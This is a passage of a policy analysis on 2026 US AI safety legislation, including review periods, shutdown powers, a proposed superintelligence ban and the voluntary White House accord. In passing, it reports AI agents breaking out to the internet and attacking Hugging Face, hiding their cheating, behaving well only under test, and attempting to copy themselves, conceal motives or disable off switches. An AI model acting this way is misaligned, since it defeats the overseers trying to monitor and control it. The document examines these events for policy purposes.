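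Warner probably didn't expect his request to succeed, but it meant that a chairman who said he was worried about AI had to block an AI safety bill in public. Two of Warner's less controversial bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time.

### Whether 45 days is enough

Warner's bill would give reviewers more time than the 30 days in the president's voluntary framework. An earlier Warner bill, S. 5061, would have given the National Security Agency at least 21 days, according to the law firm King & Spalding's analysis, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. No published study shows how long an adequate evaluation takes, and the time needed depends on what the testers are looking for.

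For rare failures, the number of computers matters more than the number of days. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that testers see it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Testers need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. If each run takes an agent two days, one copy of the agent can finish 22 runs in 45 days, so the testers would need nearly 1,400 copies running in parallel to finish in that time. The large laboratories can afford that. A government board could do it only if Congress paid for the computers or the law required developers to supply them.

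Other work cannot be sped up in this way. When a model has an ability that no earlier model had, someone must first design a test for it, and trials with human volunteers can go only as fast as the volunteers work. Some problems also take time to develop. OpenAI's agents spent about two months on the German wiki, and behaviour that builds up over two months will not appear in a six-week review. A longer review does not help with a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them, which Coxon said models now routinely do.

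Forty-five days is probably long enough to run existing tests for known dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, but too short to find unfamiliar ones. A power to extend the review when testers find something they can't explain would be more useful than a longer fixed period. Developers also keep changing a model before and after release, so even a review finished on time may cover a different version from the one people use.

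The proposals also differ in what officials could do about a model after reviewing it. S. 5061 would have given officials access but would not have required their approval or obliged the company to fix anything. Warner's later bill is stronger because its standards would be enforceable, but Roll Call's account mentions no power to hold back a model during a dispute. The Commerce Committee draft, which Stan described, included a power to block unsafe models but set no fixed period for determining which ones were unsafe.

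### Models that stay inside the company

Reviews tied to release and powers to block release do not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach. They also miss the danger that worried Hubinger most, models designing their own successors, because a company would run those models on its own computers, perhaps for months before it sold anything.

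S. 2938 would partly cover models that a company uses only internally. Its ban on unapproved release would not apply to them, because the bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. But the duty to take part in testing begins earlier, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer. The energy secretary could ask for an unreleased model and fine a company that refused. However, the company could keep using the model during the tests, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the department that a new model exists. A developer might also argue that a pure research prototype is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", the phrase that limits the bill's scope.

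Warner's reporting rule might have done more about the Hugging Face breach than his 45-day provision. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. If that had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it within 30 days, by around the end of June. The main attack began more than a week later, on 9 July, so officials could have asked before then why the test was still running. This assumes that "incident" covers events during testing and that OpenAI would have recognised the event as one, so the term would need to be defined carefully.

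The coalition wanted models examined before they are deployed "both internally and externally". Its letter does not define internal deployment, which is difficult to define because engineers run a model thousands of times while they are still training it. A law requiring an audit before each use would stop ordinary research. A workable rule might apply when a company first lets a model act unsupervised, connects it to the internet, or has it do some of the work on the next model, since the company can record each of these decisions.

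### Shutting down a copied model

An off switch works well as long as the developer controls the computers. Claude and ChatGPT run on servers that their developers run or rent, and each model stops answering when its developer stops the servers. Anthropic did this with two models in June.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's models, so the company could have cut them off during the attack. Any programs they had already planted elsewhere might have continued to run, but without the model. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test in June but chose not to. Kennedy's bill would not have affected that choice, while the House bill would have let officials make it if someone had told them what was happening.

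A developer cannot remotely shut down a model once its weights are on someone else's computer. Someone may have stolen the weights, or the developer may have published them for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do. A programmer could make the model require the developer's permission each time it starts, but whoever has the weights can run them with software that omits this check. Authorities would then have to find every machine with a copy and persuade or compel its owner to turn it off, and some of those machines would be in countries that do not obey American orders.

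The model itself might also make the copy. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that capable models know that someone may switch them off, and can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch. Researchers have caught models trying all three. A successful copy would be much harder than an attempt, because a frontier model's weights are a very large file and need expensive hardware to run. These obstacles matter less as hardware improves and models get better at breaking into data centres.

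FindLaw raised a related doubt about the House bill. One ground for a shutdown is that a system is concealing its true abilities, but if it conceals them well, officials will not know they have grounds to act. Limits on where a model can send data, close monitoring and strong protection for the weights therefore matter more than a shutdown button, and they have to be in place before anything goes wrong. A shutdown duty would still help with the kinds of accidents that have already happened and oblige companies to rehearse shutdowns, but it would be a weak defence against the runaway system Kennedy described.

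### The demands of 25 November

The Senate left Washington soon after Cruz's objection. Schatz had told reporters that senators should return at once if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session. No catastrophe occurred, and the Senate had not voted on any of the three bills when the lame-duck session began.

On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates had spoken to its reporters. Some thought the problem was technical and could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

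Four senators responded by the next day, and Mills (2026) collected their statements in *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting*. Kelly asked for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now", and compared AI with nuclear weapons, for which the country had built protections. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Van Hollen said that Congress had to act. Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately.

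Kelly's request was the most specific one short of a pause. In September he had asked only that Washington take the warnings seriously. Examiners working inside the companies could see models that were months from release or that the companies had decided never to release. Warner's 45-day review would miss the unreleased models in that second group. Bank supervision is a precedent, since federal examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Kelly did not attach his demand to a bill, and no Republican joined the four in Mills's report.

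## The Sanders bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders wanted to make it illegal to build the most capable kind of AI, whereas Hawley, Warner and Kennedy wanted the most advanced models to be tested or to have an off switch. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the plan showed that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

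Sanders planned the bill before the Anthropic researchers' warnings. In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development voluntarily, and told them he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. He and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's thread. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cited the summer's break-ins and quoted messages investigators had recovered from OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective".

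### What the bill would ban and pause

The bill treats AI systems differently depending on what they can do and how much computing went into them. The table draws on Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Kind of system | Test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban on building or deploying it |
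| Systems with "precursor" traits | Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions | Ban |
| Advanced AI | Training took 10^25 or more operations | Immediate pause; later, a federal charter for the company and approval before public release |
| Other AI | Everything else | No pause |

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The word "match" would have extended the ban to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. The text of 23 September requires a system to do better than humans, which is still a lower bar than the usual definition. A system slightly better than people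 at 51% of tasks would seem to qualify.

The threshold for the pause is a tenth of the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and the same level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, already exceeded it, so the pause would stop work on practically every new frontier model.

It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then have to submit a plan to the department before building an advanced system. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department. These powers would begin before training, so they would also apply to models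 that a company never means to release.

Individuals who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means revoking a company's charter to dissolve it. Federal regulators can already revoke a national bank's charter, but states charter most American companies, including the AI developers.

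The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls to prevent anyone from developing it abroad. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The American ban and pause would not depend on other countries' agreement.

### The argument for a ban

The sponsors' case has four steps:

1. The people building advanced AI believe that it could be catastrophic.
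2. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
3. Competition keeps any one company from stopping alone.
4. The law must therefore stop them all.

The warnings from the Anthropic researchers Coxon, Hubinger and Marks strongly support the claim about what the builders believe. Sanders already had some evidence for it, but the researchers added a probability and a date. His August letter quoted the employees' open letter of July, which warned of a "real risk" that AI progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems.

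The researchers' testimony also supports the claim about control. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and Marks said that no existing method can robustly align AI systems. But justifying a permanent ban requires a reason to think that nobody will find a method later. The Future of Life Institute was more cautious in an October 2025 statement signed by AI pioneers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the statement called for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. That condition fits the researchers' testimony better than a permanent ban does. Hubinger also described the risk from current models as low, so his testimony gives weak support to an immediate pause at 10^25 operations.

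Marks had cited commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible rivals would win. Sanders pointed out that Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and that Meta and OpenAI had made similar commitments in 2025. He told the companies that AI had now reached the critical threshold and that they were breaking their word. The companies could answer that their own tests had not put the models over that threshold, so their failure to stop does not prove that they continued because of competition.

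A simple game shows what the claim about competition implies. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, and a company that pauses while the other races scores 0. If a company scores 2 by racing while the other pauses, each would rather pause as long as the other does, and the law only has to assure each that the other will pause. If it scores 4, each would rather race whatever the other does. Both would then look for ways around the law, and the government would need inspectors and heavy penalties.

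Company leaders have described the first situation. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said something similar in February. An American law would bind their American rivals, but it would not meet their condition because both men mentioned other countries.

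Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion does not follow directly, because compulsory audits would also bind every American company. The sponsors' best answer is that if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, auditors have no reliable test for one. This is a good argument against licensing a superintelligence, but it is less persuasive against licensing next year's models, which auditors can at least test for known dangers. The bill itself would license those models once the pause ended.

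Coxon came closest of the three researchers to endorsing the conclusion when he raised the idea of a temporary ban, which supports the case for the pause. Neither Marks nor Hubinger asked for a permanent ban in their widely quoted posts.

### Whether China would take the lead

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that China would not stop just because the United States did, and that the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" without removing the risk (ITIF, 2026). Some Democrats share the worry. In February, Sam Liccardo, a California congressman, objected to Sanders's earlier call to halt the construction of data centres, writing in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century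 (Liccardo, 2026).

Sanders replied that the United States and China would have to negotiate. Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and Sanders urged Trump to agree on limits with him. "Ronald Reagan, arch-conservative, was smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, he told the Associated Press (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But neither leader gave up his missiles before their 1987 treaty, which bound both sides and let each send inspectors to the other's bases. The treaty is a precedent for the international agreement in the bill, but a poor one for stopping before such an agreement is reached.

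Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair reply to people who want no binding rules, but it doesn't address what to do about China.

The objection is weaker against the ban on superintelligence than against the pause. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first gains nothing by it. Trump, who assumes the opposite, told the United Nations on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was ahead of China "by a lot". If the lead is that large, an American halt would also delay superintelligence for some time, though it would not provide permanent safety.

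The pause is different because it covers useful models that companies can mostly control. It could also be long. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. A pause of two and a half years would probably be enough for Chinese developers to catch up, unless export controls held them back. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty, while one who liked AI could fill them quickly and write weak rules.

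### Whether anyone could enforce the definition

The bill's critics can ask how a prosecutor would prove that a system beats humans in "most" domains. Someone has to list the domains and choose which humans to compare the system with, and a model may do better than the average lawyer but worse than the best. The other half of the definition is even harder to prove, because nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity. In a post quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), Sanders used a stricter definition, calling superintelligence a mind "smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control.

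Supporters reply that laws often regulate categories whose limits need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made this argument, and Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a small online petition, repeats it. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also defines superintelligence, using long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance as criteria, according to Congress Docket's summary.

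Yampolskiy is right that vague categories are common in law, but they cause more trouble when a conviction carries 20 years in prison. American courts strike down criminal laws that do not give ordinary people fair notice of what is forbidden. Hawley and Blumenthal use their definition mainly for planning, so no one could go to prison because it is vague. Developers also often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. The computing threshold avoids this problem, because a company can work out in advance whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations. The pause would therefore be much easier to enforce than the ban.

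The list of precursor traits is meant to identify dangerous systems early, but it may cover too many systems. Taken literally, the ban on systems that can deceive humans would apply to existing models. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating before the Hugging Face breach, and Irwin cites a British government evaluation in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities". The department would have to decide how much deception counts. If it allowed none, it would probably have to take today's leading chatbots off the market.

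### What a ban would give up

Castro called the bill "a profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said these benefits were already tangible while many of the worst risks were speculative, and that safety work should continue alongside development.

Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He is right about many specialised systems. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than a thousandth of the computing that would trigger the pause. But the general models that help scientists write code and plan experiments exceed that threshold, and the pause would delay their successors.

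If better models would save a million lives a year, a two-year pause would lead to two million deaths that they could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate would find that easy to believe, but Castro would not, and this rough calculation doesn't show which of them is right about the risk. It also leaves out what a rival might do during the two years. A permanent ban is harder to justify in this way, because the losses continue every year, even if researchers eventually learn to build such systems safely.

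### Support and prospects

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and Cappelletti quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

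The bill had less organised support. The Resistbot petition had gathered 271 signatures. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the House kill switch bill, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". If a group founded out of concern about advanced AI would not endorse the ban, the sponsors had little hope of winning the 13 or more Republican votes needed to end debate in the Senate.

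Cappelletti cites a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago in which 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. This concern helps explain why Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, have both campaigned against data centres. The poll is not evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, since a voter can resent a data centre's water use without having an opinion about the risk of human extinction.

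In early September the news site Forkast found no cosponsors for the bill and called it "a legislative marker". Irwin wrote on 4 September that the bill would not advance, because the Senate had only about eight working weeks left that year and would spend most of the lame-duck session on the annual defence bill. Sanders seems to have been looking beyond that Congress. When he introduced the bill, he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

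Sanders again called for an immediate pause on 25 November, after Axios reported on fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December there was no public sign of a Senate cosponsor, a hearing or a vote on his bill. Unless both chambers pass it by 3 January, he and Casar will have to reintroduce it.

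## The case against new federal law

Sanders's ban had little support in Congress, but President Trump also opposed much milder rules. On 10 September he said that he had no concerns about extinction, that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it did not "win AI", and that it was ahead of China "by a pretty good period", Tuoi Tre News reported. Four days later he said that existing authorities were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Rozen. In a post the same day, quoted by Solender, he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX".

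House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, telling CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. On 29 September he stood with Trump and technology executives outside the White House after they had agreed on voluntary safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He evidently preferred working with the companies to regulating them. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he also thought technical progress and "elusive" consensus had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

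The administration opposed new federal duties on developers, but it did want one kind of federal AI law. In March it proposed displacing state AI laws without creating any new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

### The argument for waiting

Opponents of a new federal law argued that existing law already covers the harms, that new rules would make the United States lose its lead over China, that the extinction warnings are unfounded, and that voluntary commitments work faster than legislation.

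Someone can oppose a new federal law without being sure that AI is safe. A federal statute is hard to undo, because repealing it usually takes the same 60 Senate votes as passing it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 still gives weaker protection to emails more than 180 days old, a rule that Congress wrote when hardly anyone kept messages that long. A company, by contrast, can rewrite a safety test in a week. If AI will look very different in two years, and prosecutors can punish any harm in the meantime, Congress might do better to wait and write a law that fits the technology as it is then.

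The reasoning is sound for harms that a court can remedy, such as a break-in for which OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face. But nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether the government can already stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

### Whether existing law reaches a model before release

Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would "nab" wrongdoers. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. The table lists other powers the government has used or could use.

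| Authority | What it allows | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law (Justice Department and FBI) | Investigating and prosecuting crimes, including computer intrusion | Only if someone commits a crime while building or testing the model |
| CIA | Gathering foreign intelligence; it has no police powers | None |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Suing companies for unfair or deceptive conduct | Very little |
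| Export controls (Commerce Department) | Cutting off foreigners' access to a technology | Possible, but without a safety test or a bar on American users |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government testing for up to 30 days | Only if the developer agrees |

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Prosecutors can use it against a criminal who sends an AI agent to rob a bank. The law fits the Hugging Face breach poorly, because prosecutors would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the intrusion, and OpenAI says the agents picked the target themselves.

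Private lawsuits may work better. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the breach. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer crime law and cite the state's frontier AI statute, SB 53, to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Their use of state law is awkward for an administration that wants to displace state AI laws. Anthropic told investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

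Export controls are the strongest power on the list, since the Commerce Department used them in June to force two Anthropic models offline. But they concern foreigners' access, so a company that could check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. President Joe Biden's 2023 order relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

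That left the voluntary testing programme under Trump's June order. According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), White House officials reviewed the programme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. It included a classified threshold for which models it covers. Some officials had apparently wanted more. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models.

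Trump was right that existing law can punish criminals who misuse AI. But existing law gives the government no dependable way to examine a model before release, and the senators' bills dealt mostly with such examinations.

### The lead over China

The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan described the country as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House then believed that the best way to win was to leave commercial developers alone. Rules that bind only American companies impose burdens that Chinese companies avoid, and preparing a model for government testing takes some engineers away from improving it.

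How much this matters depends on the rule. Suppose American models lead by eight months and a law adds a 45-day review before each public release. The lead in publicly available models would fall to about six and a half months and stay there, because developers could work on their next models during the review. The delays would add up only if a developer had to finish each review before using a model to build the next one. Four generations of models would then lose six months, most of the lead. Trump's objection is therefore strong against a long pause, and against reviews of models used for AI research, but weak against a short check before public release.

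China already regulates AI, although Trump wrote on 14 September that Xi Jinping had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". Since August 2023 Chinese regulators have required a security assessment before a company offers the public a chatbot that could sway public opinion. The regulators are mainly looking for forbidden political content, but the requirement has evidently not stopped Chinese developers from competing.

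An agreement with China would remove much of the disadvantage that Trump fears from one-sided American rules. He rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at his September summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He could reasonably doubt that China would honor an agreement, and nobody has a proven way to verify what a foreign laboratory is training. But turning down talks weakens his claim that American rules must always be one-sided.

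The administration also promoted light regulation abroad. In September it pressed members of the G20, the forum of large economies that the United States chaired in 2026, to take a hands-off approach to AI, Tuoi Tre News reported. Earlier in the year Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had argued for sector-by-sector rules at a summit in New Delhi, where the final declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk.

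The United States has a good commercial reason to discourage AI regulation across the G20. Foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act bind American companies that sell in those markets, and a developer facing twenty different testing regimes would spend a lot on lawyers. Discouraging regulation makes less sense as a way of staying ahead of China, which is a G20 member. If regulation slows whoever adopts it, the United States should want China to have more of it. Common international standards would also spread the cost of safety across all the competitors.

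### The hoax charge

There is good evidence that Coxon, Hubinger and Marks believe their own warnings, which counts against calling those warnings a hoax. They may still be wrong, and critics such as Gary Marcus have given reasons to think so. Trump relied on suspicion in his post, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He made no argument about what AI systems can do.

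Companies sometimes ask for regulation, usually for rules they expect to survive. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, while smaller rivals complained that its limits on advertising would protect the market leader. That history is a reason to read the AI companies' proposals closely, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Anthropic's share prospectus is no better as evidence that the danger is real. It warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), but companies can be sued for leaving out a risk, so their lawyers tend to include remote ones.

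More importantly, doubts about extinction are a weak argument against most of the Senate proposals, because the case for them does not depend on that risk. Someone who thinks the risk is zero can still want the government to know whether a model helps terrorists make nerve gas, or to be told within days when an AI agent breaks into a company's systems. Of the main bills, only Sanders's ban would lose most of its justification without the extinction risk.

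### The White House accord

The fourth claim, that voluntary commitments are faster, had a real test. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's thread, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence:

- Anthropic (Dario Amodei)
- Google (Sundar Pichai)
- Meta (Mark Zuckerberg)
- Nvidia (Jensen Huang)
- OpenAI (Greg Brockman)
- xAI (Elon Musk)

Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, were not among the six companies that signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord with Trump. The accord's name is misleading, because it deals with frontier models in general. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump had signed an order that day requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

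The agreement fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the agreement's four "layers of controls and audits". The agreement set no dates, so officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. The White House's announcement of the dates lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

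| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Dates set on 3 December | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can overrule executives |
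| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether outsiders ever see the reports |

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. One of its strengths is that monitoring starts during training, so it should cover unreleased models like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A review tied to public release would miss such models. But the companies promised only to fix the problems they find, not to hold a model back until they have fixed them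 or to tell the government what they found.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Mascellino reports that it created no new regulatory requirements. A company that breaks its promises therefore faces no fine and can keep releasing models.

A company that broke the accord could lose customers, and the Federal Trade Commission could sue it if it falsely told them it had met the terms. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be honest about their compliance but not much reason to comply, since a company that missed a deadline and admitted it would have deceived nobody. The president could also put pressure on a company through federal contracts or another export order.

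That kind of pressure depends on whether the president wants to use it. The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no public evidence that the gift affected the accord, but a rival could fairly wonder whether Trump's officials would treat OpenAI as strictly as Anthropic, which they had already fought in court. A statute with fixed penalties would ease that worry, though officials would still decide when to enforce it.

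The companies had made similar promises before. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI told the Biden White House that independent experts would take part in testing their models before release. They arranged some outside tests, but nobody could force them to show testers everything. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating such commitments as permanent could produce a decade of promises with "no enforceable accountability to show for it".

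### The first months

No statute could have been passed in the three weeks it took to get the accord signed. The companies and officials then needed another nine weeks to agree on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. For the board committees, the companies agreed only to "aim" for a meeting by the end of January, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies would meet them.

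A more basic problem is that the auditors may not be independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and publish a favourable report. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the concern has a close precedent in accounting. Enron's auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that barred auditors from selling many such services to their clients and created a board to inspect auditors.

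Internal teams under the accord also have a weakness, because they would help only if executives listened to them. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Senators who wanted a statute had replied to this argument before the accord was signed. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in the letter Solender obtained that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer". In November, when Mark Kelly demanded examiners inside the companies, the accord had not yet obliged anyone to hire an auditor. Many voters also had doubts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

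Cruz, who blocked Warner's bill on the day of the signing, could answer that a voluntary accord was at least in force, while the Senate had passed nothing. The signatories did not present the accord as a substitute for law. Its text leaves open the possibility of later "laws or regulations", and Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, by contrast, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

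The best evidence for voluntary action came from outside the accord. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Congress had never imposed such a delay on anyone. But none of Anthropic's rivals had to follow, and Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation in the same essay.

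## OpenAI's request for mandatory rules and its relation to the senators' calls

OpenAI asked Congress for binding law on 9 September, almost three weeks before its president signed the voluntary White House accord. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), writing that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

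Lehane addressed several audiences in the same post, and some press accounts ran his requests together.

| Audience | What Lehane asked for or said |
|---|---|
| Congress | Common testing and independent assessment; stronger cybersecurity; incident reporting; national preparedness; shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement |
| States | Keep legislating until Congress acts, starting with four California bills |
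| Other AI companies | Build voluntary standards now, beginning with the monitoring of models |
| Governments in general | Agree on when and how development should slow or stop |
| OpenAI itself | It already monitors Astra's full working, including its written reasoning, and tests the model's alignment before wider use inside the company |

The federal rules would apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and Lehane wanted Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He asked legislators to spare start-ups and to avoid turning a safety law into a restriction on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

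He left out most of the mechanics because OpenAI had published them on 2 June in a blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that:

- the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff;
- an outside auditor check every year whether each large developer is following the safety rules;
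- assessors with a certificate from the testing office periodically examine what a test before release would miss, including models that a company uses only internally;
- developers protect their model weights from theft, report serious incidents and face penalties if they break the rules.

Progress towards recursive self-improvement is the hardest of these subjects to regulate, because there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI had just published some figures, which Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, but most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had still needed a person to step in at some point.

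The second figure is probably the more useful one for a regulator. Suppose agents do a fraction f of the research and work s times as fast as people. If the steps have to happen in order, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

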